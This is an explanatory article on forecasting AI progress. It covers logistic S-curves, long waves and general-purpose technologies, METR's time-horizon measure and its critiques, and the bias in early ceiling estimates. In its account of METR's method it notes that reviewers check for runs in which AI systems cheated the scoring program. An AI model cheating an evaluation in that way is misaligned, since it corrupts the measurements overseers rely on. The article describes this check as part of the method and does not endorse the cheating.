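# Forecasting AI progress with models of technology waves

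## Background: S-curves, technology waves and general-purpose technologies

An S-curve is growth that starts slowly, speeds up and then slows towards a ceiling. Economists and engineers have found this pattern in the spread of crops, machines and household goods, and some forecasters now apply it to artificial intelligence. They treat AI as one or more technology waves, where a wave is the rise and levelling off of one technical approach or of a cluster of related technologies.

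AI could be early on its S-curve, about halfway up or close to a limit, and the forecast depends heavily on which. Early on the curve, the gains still to come are many times larger than the gains so far. A symmetrical S-curve grows fastest at its midpoint, when half the total gain is still to come, and each year after that brings a smaller gain. Near the limit, little improvement remains unless another technique starts a new S-curve.

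### The logistic function

The usual formula for an S-curve is the logistic function:

y(t) = K / (1 + exp(−(t − m)/w))

Here y is the quantity of interest at time t, for example the percentage of factories that use electric motors. K is the ceiling, which the curve approaches but never reaches. The midpoint m is the date when y equals half of K. The width w, in years, sets how long the rise takes. Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes about 4.4 times w.

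An equivalent way to write the curve shows why it bends:

dy/dt = (y/w) × (1 − y/K)

Growth at any moment depends on the current level, y, and on the fraction of the ceiling K that remains, 1 − y/K. While y is small, that fraction is close to 1 and the curve is almost exponential, growing at a rate of about 1/w a year. As y approaches K, growth slows towards zero.

Suppose the ceiling is 100, the midpoint is year 10 and the width is 2 years. The curve is at about 5 in year 4, 12 in year 6, 27 in year 8, 50 in year 10, 73 in year 12 and 88 in year 14. The quantity grows about 2.5-fold between years 4 and 6, 1.9-fold between years 8 and 10, and 1.2-fold between years 12 and 14. Percentage growth falls from the start, while the number of points added each year rises until the midpoint. Two people looking at the curve in year 8 can therefore disagree about whether progress is slowing, if one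 measures percentage growth and the other measures points added.

The logistic function comes from the study of populations. Marchetti and Nakicenovic (1979), in *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model*, trace it to Verhulst in 1838 and to Pearl, who rediscovered it in the 1920s. They prefer it to other S-shaped functions because its parameters are easy to interpret and estimate. The choice of function affects forecasts. Growth is fastest at 50% of the ceiling on the logistic curve, but at about 37% on the Gompertz curve, a common alternative. A forecaster who correctly identifies the moment of fastest growth would therefore expect more growth to follow under the Gompertz curve than under the logistic.

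### Four meanings of "wave"

Writers on technology use the word "wave" for at least four things. Sometimes they mean the performance of a technique, such as the speed of a chip or the share of test questions a program answers correctly. Sometimes they mean diffusion, the spread of a technology among people, firms and countries. Journalists and investors often mean the money and attention a technology attracts, which can grow and collapse before many people use it. Economists who write about long waves mean slow movements in the output, prices or productivity of a whole economy.

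The logistic function suits diffusion better than it suits performance, investment or attention. Diffusion has a natural ceiling, because no more than 100% of firms can adopt a machine. Performance often has no obvious ceiling, so anyone fitting an S-curve to it has to estimate or assume one. Investment and attention often rise and then fall, whereas a logistic growth curve only rises.

Electric power in the United States shows that a single technology's adoption and productivity waves can be many years apart. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2003) dates electricity's arrival to 1894, when the hydroelectric station at Niagara Falls started up. Together with alternating current, the station made it cheaper to produce power and send it over long distances. Electricity then supplied about 1% of the horsepower in the median manufacturing industry. Factories adopted it very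 rapidly between 1899 and 1919, and adoption reached a plateau in 1929, by which time nearly 70% of households also had electric service. Growth in output per hour fell as electrification began in the 1890s and started to recover only after 1915, once power grids and smaller motors had spread. A forecaster in 1910 would have correctly found that factories were adopting electricity quickly and that productivity growth had yet to recover.

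### Growth and substitution curves

Three bodies of research underlie current wave forecasts of AI. The one closest to the formula above deals with how new products and methods replace old ones. An early case is hybrid corn, which American farmers began adopting in the 1930s. Griliches (1960) reported that adoption followed an S-shaped curve almost everywhere, with the fastest change near the midpoint. He had fitted a separate logistic curve to each of 132 districts, with its own starting date, speed and ceiling (Stokey, 2021, *Technology diffusion*). The starting date, which he defined as the point when hybrid corn reached 10% of the acreage, ranged from 1935 in parts of Iowa and Illinois to 1949 in parts of Alabama. Where hybrid seed was most profitable, seed companies offered it earlier, farmers adopted it faster and its final share was higher. The ceiling therefore depended partly on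 local economic conditions and was not a fixed property of the seed. The curves fitted the data closely, although he chose the ceilings by hand.

Mansfield (1961), in *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation*, asked why some innovations spread from firm to firm faster than others. He tested a model of imitation on twelve innovations in four industries (coal, steel, brewing and railways). Innovations spread faster when they were more profitable and slower when they required a larger investment. According to Stokey, the time until half of the firms had adopted an innovation ranged from 0.9 to 15 years and averaged 7.8.

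Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, applied similar reasoning to households buying a product for the first time. If F is the share of eventual buyers who have already bought, the chance that a remaining one buys in the next short period is p + qF. The constant p represents people who buy on their own initiative, and q represents those who imitate earlier buyers. When p is zero, the model reduces to the logistic function. On past data for eleven products, the model predicted the size and timing of the sales peak well, and Bass also used it to make a long-range forecast of colour television sales.

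Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, left out economics and tracked only the market share f of a new technology competing with an older one that meets the same need. Their central assumption was that once the new technology has won a few per cent of the market, it will take the rest along a logistic curve. The ratio f/(1 − f) then forms a straight line over time on a logarithmic scale, which makes it easy to extrapolate. Peterka (1977), in *Macrodynamics of Technological Change*, reproduces their list of seventeen substitutions, each with a "takeover time", the time the new technology takes to go from 10% to 90% of the market. The takeover time is 58 years for synthetic rubber replacing natural rubber and 10.5 years for the basic oxygen furnace replacing the open hearth in steelmaking.

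The lines fit remarkably well, but a collection of substitutions is unlikely to include a technology that won 3% of a market and then faded. The fit therefore does not establish that a newcomer with a few per cent of a market will usually win. One entry, plastic replacing metal in cars, was also mostly a forecast. It placed the midpoint at 1981, ten years after publication, but cars are still mostly metal by weight.

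Marchetti and Nakicenovic extended the method to several competing technologies and obtained close fits in about 300 examples from energy systems, but they noted that their model could not predict the introduction of a new technology. Nuclear power had only just entered the market, so they had a starting point for it but no reliable slope, and they chose cautious values. An AI forecaster faces the same limits with the next wave, even after fitting the current one perfectly.

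### Long waves

A second line of research studies long waves, which are proposed cycles of roughly 40 to 60 years in the whole economy, each tied to a cluster of new technologies. They are chiefly associated with the Russian economist Nikolai Kondratiev. According to the HET Website, a reference site on the history of economic thought, he published a first sketch in 1922 and identified fluctuations of 45 to 60 years in 1925. He removed the long-run trend from series of prices and output and looked for cycles in what remained. He also argued that wars, gold discoveries and inventions, which most economists treated as outside shocks, were part of the cycle.

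Joseph Schumpeter saw innovation as the main cause of economic waves. In *The Analysis of Economic Change* (1935), he defined an innovation as a change in production that no series of small steps could achieve. Adding mail coaches, for example, never produces a railway. In his account, firms in a railway boom borrow and spend for years before the new lines carry much traffic, so spending grows faster than output and business prospers. When the new services reach the market, they displace older ones, firms repay their loans and the economy goes through a period of liquidation and adjustment. Carlota Perez later built on this tradition with a theory that each technological revolution has a speculative first half and a broad-based second half.

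Economists still disagree about whether long waves exist, largely for statistical reasons (Silverberg 2003, *Long Waves*). Identifying a 50-year cycle takes at least 100 to 200 years of annual data. Analysts must also remove the trend first, and without a good argument for its shape, they can produce almost any long cycle by choosing a different trend. Silverberg adds that Schumpeter did not expect cycles of constant length. A theory of recurring upheavals without a fixed period can help forecasters describe a technology's present stage, but they can't use it to date the next upheaval.

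Some studies have combined the two traditions. The working paper *Patterns of Change* (1985), for example, examined substitution curves and long waves together, using American data on energy, steel and merchant ships.

### General-purpose technologies

The third tradition starts from the observation that a few technologies matter far more than the rest. A general-purpose technology is one that is used across the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out these properties in 1995, and Jovanovic and Rousseau restate them as follows:

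- **Pervasiveness:** the technology spreads to most sectors.
- **Improvement:** it gets better over time and so keeps lowering costs for its users.
- **Innovation spawning:** it makes it easier to invent and produce new products or processes.

Most technologies have each property of a general-purpose technology to some degree, as Jovanovic and Rousseau acknowledge, so the category has no sharp boundary. They found that electricity was more pervasive than information technology, while information technology improved faster and led to more innovation. The price of computing fell at least 100 times faster than the price of electricity had, but computers spread more slowly. Adoption of electricity stopped accelerating around 1905, eleven years after its arrival, while adoption of information technology stopped accelerating around 1997, 26 years after Intel's first microprocessor. Rapid improvement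 in a technology is therefore, on its own, poor evidence that it will spread quickly.

Innovation spawning also complicates the idea of a ceiling. Electric service became worth its cost to most American households only after 1915, when inventors had begun to produce electrical appliances. An estimate of household demand made in 1900 from existing uses would have put the ceiling far too low. The same problem arises for AI if it is a general-purpose technology. Dhar (2023) argues in *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* that pre-trained models have made it one. These models learn from very large bodies of general data before being applied to particular tasks, and can take on many tasks they were not specifically trained for. An earlier system that had learned to predict pneumonia from one hospital's records would not necessarily work at another hospital nearby.

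### The usual three waves of AI

Histories of AI commonly describe three waves with two slumps between them. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022) note in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* that interest in the field receded after the original excitement of the 1950s and again after a second wave in the 1980s. Researchers call these slumps "AI winters" and usually place them in the 1970s and around 1990.

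AI programs of the 1950s and 1960s worked mainly by search. A game-playing program, for instance, explored possible sequences of moves and picked a promising one. According to Dhar, this approach stalled because search alone helped little with problems that require knowledge of the world, such as medical diagnosis.

Expert systems, the best-known products of the 1980s wave, were an attempt to supply that knowledge. Specialists described how they reasoned, and engineers turned these descriptions into if-then rules. Mycin, an early system, used such rules to diagnose blood diseases. But developing the rules could take years or even decades, and large rule sets became brittle and made errors of common sense. Neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units, also attracted new interest in the 1980s.

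The current wave is based on deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. Most accounts date it from about 2012, when such a network won a prominent image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Deep networks learn the relevant features of an image or a medical note from the raw data, whereas earlier learning programs depended on people to pick them out. The large language models behind systems such as ChatGPT are built with deep learning.

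This division into three reflects the rise and fall of interest at least as much as changes in technique. Dhar divides the history by method and gets five stages instead: search, expert systems, machine learning from curated data, deep learning, and pre-trained models. Machine learning from data took shape in the late 1980s and the 1990s, so a productive new approach was beginning during the second slump.

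The number of waves counted affects any forecast based on their past frequency. Three waves that began around 1956, 1980 and 2012 are on average 28 years apart. Counting five approaches instead, from the late 1950s to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 pre-trained language model, gives an average gap of about 15 years. With so few cases, neither average deserves much weight. The count also changes the age of the present wave. At the end of 2026, it is about fourteen years old if pre-trained models continue the deep learning wave, and about six if they began a new one.

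## Choosing what to measure

To say how far the present wave of AI has come, a forecaster first needs a quantity to plot against time. That choice can settle whether the curve levels off before anyone fits it. Suppose that a task consists of n steps and that an AI system gets each step wrong with probability ε, whatever happened on the others. It completes the whole task with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. The longest task it completes half the time then has this many steps:

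n = ln(1/2) / ln(1 − ε) ≈ 0.69/ε

If errors are independent, a system with a 1% error rate per step has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. An error rate of 0.5% raises that length to 138 steps, and 0.25% to 277. If the error rate halves every year, accuracy on single steps rises from 99% to 99.5% to 99.75%, while task length doubles every year. A forecaster who plots accuracy would place AI close to its ceiling, while plotting task length for the same system would show exponential growth. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) makes the general point that task length is an unbounded measure obtained by transforming a bounded one, the error rate.

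### Accuracy, counts and inputs

Accuracy on a test cannot exceed 100%, and the practical ceiling is often lower because some answer keys contain mistakes. Scores on any test that AI systems eventually master therefore follow something like an S-curve, whose midpoint depends on how hard the questions are. Once scores flatten near the top, the test can no longer show whether the technology has slowed. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, had this problem in June when it ran Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve, and METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities without writing more hard tasks (METR, 2026).

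Counts of papers or notable systems have no ceiling. They don't measure how much each item matters, and they grow when more people publish, whatever they discover. Running totals need particular care because they can never fall. If releases bunch together and then thin out, the total traces an S-curve even if each new system is a bigger advance than the last. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) used similar counts to report that the company's researchers, helped by coding agents (AI systems that write and run software), were contributing code faster and running more experiments. OpenAI warned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with these figures, since research has many possible bottlenecks.

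Inputs such as computing power, money and electricity are measured in units that mean the same thing at every level, unlike test scores. These measures have no maximum, though budgets and power supplies limit the inputs in practice. However, they don't show how much performance improves as inputs grow. Error typically falls as a power law in computing power, according to *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, so each doubling of computing power cuts the error by the same fraction. That fraction depends on the exponent. If error is proportional to C^(−0.5), where C is computing power, halving the error takes four times as much computing power. With an exponent of −0.1, it takes about a thousand times as much. Better algorithms can also lower the error without more computing power, and a chart of inputs would not show that improvement.

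### How the time horizon works

The measure behind many claims of exponential progress is the time horizon, which METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced. It is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. METR chose human time because it strongly predicts whether a model will succeed. The calculation has five steps:

1. METR assembles self-contained tasks that a program can score. Its January 2026 suite has 228 of them. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), 66 are software actions that take a person less than a minute, 157 are longer tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning, and five are research-engineering problems.
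2. Professionals with about five years' experience on average attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. Where METR has no reliable times, it mostly uses an expert's estimate.
3. The AI system attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated the scoring program.
4. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, with p as the chance of success and t as the task's length in minutes: ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t.
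5. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p equals one half.

The logistic function here describes how one system's success rate falls as tasks get longer, not how a quantity changes over time, as it does in a growth curve. If α is 4.2 and β is 0.6, for example, the left side of the equation is zero at 50% success, so log₂ t is 7 and the horizon is 128 minutes. At 80% success the left side is about 1.39, which gives a horizon of 26 minutes. The same two parameters determine both horizons, so the 80% horizon is not a separate check on the 50% one, as METR (2026) acknowledged in a January note on the method's limitations.

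METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page with its running results, warns against several misreadings. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the system works for two hours, since AI agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems does not count as completing a thousand-hour task. A system with a two-hour horizon does not have a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its failures were random errors at independent steps, nearly all of those tasks would have shown mixed results over six attempts. The formula at the start of this section explains why a horizon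 can grow exponentially, but it poorly describes how these systems fail.

### METR's series, 2025–2026

The March 2025 study found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks, increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and re-estimated 14 models. The doubling times, with confidence intervals where METR gave them, came out as follows:

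| Models released | Original suite | Revised suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days, using old estimates for the earliest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The trend's starting year makes more difference than the task suite. A doubling time of 196 days multiplies the horizon by 3.6 in a year, and one of 89 days multiplies it by about 17. The suite still matters, because its revision cut the estimated horizons of two 2023 versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the trend line steeper. METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty than the old ones.

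The suite had too few long tasks to measure the next models precisely. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the model could solve 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, so few tasks remained that could distinguish it from a stronger model. METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. That model's result is best read as 16 hours or more, with no useful upper limit.

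*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the series in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, gives the main results: recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The new suite includes much longer tasks. Models still do worse than people on work that calls for judgement.

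### How far to trust the hours

Human completion times are least certain for the longest tasks, where they now matter most. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January suite, and the other lengths were estimates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* found that 96 of the 162 tasks above the one-minute group had measured lengths. The results have also become more sensitive to how the data are modelled. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

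These errors affect the level of the curve more than its slope. In a pseudonymous reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through to the final results. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. ErnestScribbler did not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could also change the doubling time.

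Another problem is that doublings of the time horizon may not be equally difficult. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the relationship from the data and found that this is roughly true except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly rises. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold gain. Their models also predicted success on tasks not used for fitting better than a METR-style baseline did, on all twelve scores they used. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the methods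 give nearly the same results for the strongest systems.

This criticism therefore doesn't undermine the recent part of METR's trend, but extending the trend is less secure. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising in a straight line with length for tasks longer than those in the suite. If difficulty levels off again somewhere beyond a day, the horizon will jump without a matching gain in ability, and a forecaster could mistake the jump for a new wave. If difficulty instead rises more steeply there, steady progress in ability will look like the approach to a ceiling.

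Very long tasks may be collections of shorter ones. Cotra, who works at METR, points out that several people can't usefully share the work of debugging one failing test, whereas a month-long software project splits fairly well and a project of several years almost always does. A system that reliably completed 80-hour tasks might therefore make continuous progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly could take two months. To the extent that it does work, the horizon would stop being informative somewhere above a few weeks.

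The time horizon has no built-in ceiling, and METR sees no slowdown in the data that would justify fitting one. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four plausible curve shapes to the January data and found that they matched it equally well but produced very different forecasts.

### Composite indices

A composite index combines many tests, so it can keep measuring progress after systems score 100% on any one of them. The best known is the Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI. It uses item-response theory, the statistical method behind many standardised exams, to estimate each AI system's ability and each test's difficulty from the pattern of scores. In this method, a system's chance of success depends on the gap between its ability and the test's difficulty. Ability has no upper limit, and new, harder tests can extend the scale as long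 as some systems take both old and new ones. However, as Nguyen and Fithian note, a point on the index has no meaning outside it, whereas anyone can picture a two-hour task.

They also show how closely the two kinds of measure can agree. They used METR's data to estimate an ability score for each system, and the rescaled scores matched the logarithm of METR's time horizons almost perfectly (an R² of 0.996). Steady growth in ability and exponential growth in hours can thus be the same finding on different scales. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that no scale is the right one. No measure of AI has a unit that always represents the same improvement, the way a degree Celsius always represents the same increase in temperature. Whether progress looks exponential or appears to be hitting a wall therefore depends partly on the scale used.

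In November 2026, METR assessed how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded, partly from Epoch's index, that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. This comparison assumes that a point gained on the index in 2026 is worth as much as one gained in 2024. The measured pace also depends on the choice of tests. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures that draw mainly on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and companies have deliberately trained their models. It cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose quality is harder to check.

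### Test tasks and work inside AI companies

Most of these measures use tasks designed for testing. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared them with records of real work at OpenAI and Google. The comparison used horizons, meaning the task length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time. Naam converted the Epoch index scores of the companies' models into METR-style horizons, which were 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as on Google's. The best model available on 1 September had an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

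OpenAI's own publications support part of this. The November report that Naam relies on, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), covers both how coding agents help researchers and where the agents remain uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models. On these numbers, the 50% horizon inside OpenAI is roughly two to four hours. METR's latest figure is about a working week, or 40 hours, so the gap at 50% success is roughly 10- to 20-fold, which is still large but far smaller than 133-fold.

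The internal success rate also seems to fall unusually slowly with task length. The 80% horizon was a fifth of the 50% horizon in the worked example above, but inside OpenAI it would be a tenth or a twentieth. That pattern would arise if the kind of work mattered more than its length, as the contrast between monitoring training runs and writing inference code suggests. An agent can manage some tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days and still fail at many short ones, which helps reconcile Naam's 12 minutes with OpenAI's statement in September that it had built an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks of that length.

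METR's results page gives two reasons to expect much of the gap. Its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it. METR also times people who are new to the project. An insider would finish the same job sooner, so the same work counts as longer in METR's suite than in a company's records. Naam's benchmark figures are also converted from another index, and 26.7 hours at 80% success implies a 50% horizon well beyond the 16 hours that METR could measure reliably before November. Moss argues that METR's 80% horizons are themselves wrong by an order of magnitude.

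Naam responds to three other objections: that Epoch's index may be the wrong basis for the conversion, that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies, and that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. The last objection could matter a great deal at an 80% threshold. If a tenth of the tasks were impossible, an agent would need to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than a fifth were impossible, even an agent that completed all the others would have no 80% horizon.

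Naam makes a strong case against reading METR's hours as hours of ordinary work that AI can take over. The case against METR's trend is weaker, because four months at one company is a short record and the tasks changed during it. OpenAI reported in September that researchers were giving agents increasingly complex work, so success rates could stay flat even as the agents improved. METR's fixed set of tasks avoids that problem, but it covers the kind of easily checked work that companies target in training. A forecast of technical progress can reasonably use the slope of METR's series. Company records are the better starting point for forecasting how much work AI will do, even though they are new and few.

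### A checklist for judging a measure

Nguyen and Fithian propose five questions for any measure that ties AI ability to an outside scale such as human time. The list below adapts them and adds three for wave forecasts.

- **Relevance:** Do the tasks resemble the work that the forecast is about?
- **One dimension:** Can a single number describe a system's ability, or do systems have different strengths that an average would hide?
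- **A sound scale:** Does the outside scale mean the same thing for every task, and did someone measure it or guess?
- **Prediction:** Does the scale predict success? Human time does so for METR's software tasks, but METR found only a weak link for questions about videos.
- **Equal steps:** Does a doubling, or a gain of ten points, represent the same improvement everywhere on the scale?
- **Source of the ceiling:** If the curve levels off, is the limit in the technology or in the test?
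- **Room at the top:** How many tasks can still separate the best system from a better one?
- **Change of scale:** Does the conclusion hold if one plots error rates instead of accuracy, or logarithms instead of hours?

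## Fitting a single S-curve and dating its midpoint

A forecaster fitting one S-curve to a chosen measure must decide which formula to use, how to treat errors in the data, how to estimate the curve's ceiling, width and midpoint, and how to infer the technology's stage from those estimates. The ceiling usually matters most to the forecast, but early data contain very little information about it.

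### Choosing the curve

Most forecasters use the logistic curve, the Gompertz curve or the Bertalanffy–Richards curve, which biologists developed to describe the growth of fish and other animals. The last of these adds a shape parameter, β, to the logistic growth equation:

dy/dt = (y/w) × (1 − (y/K)^β)

Setting β to 1 gives the logistic curve. As β approaches zero, with w rescaled to match, the equation becomes the Gompertz curve. When β is two-thirds, growth is fastest at 46% of the ceiling, compared with 50% for the logistic curve and 37% for the Gompertz curve. A forecaster who knows that growth was fastest when the measure stood at 100 would therefore put the ceiling at 200 with the logistic curve, 215 with a β of two-thirds, and 272 with the Gompertz curve.

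Logistic growth is close to exponential at first, while a Gompertz curve's percentage growth rate falls steeply from the start. Several years of steady doubling, as in METR's time horizons, are therefore evidence against a Gompertz curve for that measure.

Wagenvoort (2026) reviews earlier comparisons in the Oxford doctoral thesis *A brief exploration of S-curves* and finds that no curve fits best overall. For example, American mobile phones and tractors followed the logistic curve more closely, while Dutch cars were closer to the Gompertz. In a later chapter, Wagenvoort compares 120 historical series and settles on a β of about two-thirds. Estimating β separately for each technology adds a fourth parameter, and a short series rarely has enough data for that. It is safer to fix β, repeat the fit with another value and treat the difference between the results as part of the uncertainty.

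### Levels or logarithms

Most fitting programs use least squares, choosing the parameters that minimise the sum of the squared gaps between curve and data. The result depends on whether the gaps are measured in levels or in logarithms. If a quantity grows from 10 to 1,000 and the curve misses both values by 10%, the misses in levels are 1 and 100. Their squares are 1 and 10,000, so the early data hardly count. In logarithms, the two misses count equally. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted Spain's COVID-19 cases in logarithms to avoid giving too much weight to later dates.

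Fitting the S-curve to the logarithm of a measure makes sense when the measure's errors grow in proportion to its size, as is roughly true of time horizons, while raw values are better if the errors stay about the same size.

### The Fisher–Pry transform

The straight-line plot that Fisher and Pry used for market shares works for any logistic curve with a known ceiling:

ln(y/(K − y)) = (t − m)/w

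The forecaster calculates the left-hand side for each data point and fits a straight line to the results. The slope of the line is 1/w, and the line crosses zero at the midpoint, m.

The distance to the midpoint, measured in widths, then shows how far along the technology is. It has reached 5% of its ceiling three widths before the midpoint, 12% two widths before and 27% one width before.

When the ceiling is unknown, the forecaster can try many values of K, fit a line to the transformed points for each, and keep the value that gives the smallest squared errors. The transformed points bend downwards if K is too high and upwards if it is too low. This bend is the only evidence about the ceiling in the data, and it is very slight early on.

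### Why early data cannot fix the ceiling

Two logistic curves both start at 1 and have a width of one period. One has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 1,000. The last column of the table shows a third curve, explained below.

| Periods elapsed | Ceiling 100 | Ceiling 1,000 | Ceiling 1,000, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.5 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 16.9 | 19.7 | 17.4 |
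| 8 | 97 | 749 | 672 |

After 1.5 periods the first two curves are 3% apart, so a single measurement would need a standard error of about 1.5% to separate them by two standard errors. After three periods the gap is 17%, and a standard error of 8% would be enough.

That comparison is too generous because it treats the growth rate and starting level as known, when in practice the forecaster has to estimate both from the same data. The third curve also has a ceiling of 1,000, but it starts 2% higher and grows 5% more slowly. For the first three periods it stays within about 3% of the curve with a ceiling of 100. With seven measurements, one every half period, and random errors of 5%, the two curves would fit about equally well. Five periods later, the third curve is nearly seven times as high as the other.

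Few measures of AI are that precise. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, spanned a twelvefold range.

The difficulty comes from the growth equation, in which the ceiling affects growth only through the factor 1 − y/K. This factor is 0.99 when a technology has reached 1% of its ceiling and 0.95 when it has reached 5%, and a slightly lower growth rate would have almost the same effect. Early data can rule out a ceiling just above the present level, since growth would already have slowed sharply, but not a very high one, because a logistic curve with a distant ceiling starts out almost exponential. In the example, pure exponential growth reaches 20.1 after three periods, compared with 19.7 for the curve with a ceiling of 1,000.

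This weakness matters most for young technologies. *Beyond S-curves* (2022) found that S-curve forecasts were mostly about as accurate as forecasts from ARIMA, a standard method that extrapolates a series from its own recent values. But for a minority of emerging technologies, the percentage error was about a hundred times larger.

### The bias towards low ceilings

Wagenvoort used simulations to test whether ceilings estimated from early data are too high about as often as too low, or are biased in one direction. Each simulated series followed a logistic curve with a ceiling of 10,000 and a growth rate of 0.3 a year, equivalent to a width of 3.3 years. Each had 50 annual observations, with random errors of about 10% at early stages, added on the Fisher–Pry scale. Wagenvoort varied where this 50-year window ended, from 1% to 95% of the ceiling, and simulated and fitted 10,000 series for each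 end point.

With only the first 5% of the rise observed, the estimated ceilings came out as follows, as multiples of the true one:

| Fitting method | Median estimate | Middle half of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher–Pry scale, matching the simulated errors | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.55 |
| Levels | 0.7 | 0.2 to 20 |

On the Fisher–Pry scale, at least three-quarters of the ceiling estimates were too low, typically by more than half. The estimated midpoint was also too early, about seven years after the last observation instead of ten. A typical forecast followed the true curve to about 20% of the ceiling, then flattened while the simulated technology kept growing. Fitting in levels gave a better median estimate but was far less reliable, and a quarter of its estimates were more than 20 times the true ceiling.

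The downward bias lasted until 30–40% of the rise was visible. It faded sooner in some other runs, at about 25% when new observations lengthened the series and below 20% for Gompertz curves. Estimates of the growth rate and of the size of the errors were roughly right at every stage.

Wagenvoort attributes the bias to the geometry of S-curves because it appeared with several kinds of error, but a result in the appendix suggests that the fitting method also contributes. When the errors were proportional to the level and the fit used the logarithm of y, errors of 10% caused almost no bias, and Wagenvoort raised them to 25% to produce a bias comparable to the main simulation's. Early in the curve, however, proportional errors of 10% generate nearly the same data as the main simulation's errors, so much of the bias in the main simulation probably comes from fitting on the Fisher–Pry scale with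 an unknown ceiling. For a technology at an early stage, fitting the logarithm of y directly seems better, although single estimates will still be far off.

Practitioners had noticed the same tendency. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, drew on more than 15,000 fits made over 22 years and warned that every fitting program is biased towards a low ceiling. He recommended repeating the fit with different weights on the data and keeping the highest ceiling that seemed reasonable, usually the one from the fit that gave recent data the most weight. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later, which he noted was within the expected error. Keeping the highest reasonable ceiling has no statistical basis, though, and two careful people could disagree about what is reasonable.

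Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, ran about 35,000 fits on simulated data to test how much of an S-curve is needed to estimate its ceiling. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the curve and the error on each point is below 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one with 90% confidence. That is precise enough for many purposes, but half of the total gain has already happened by then.

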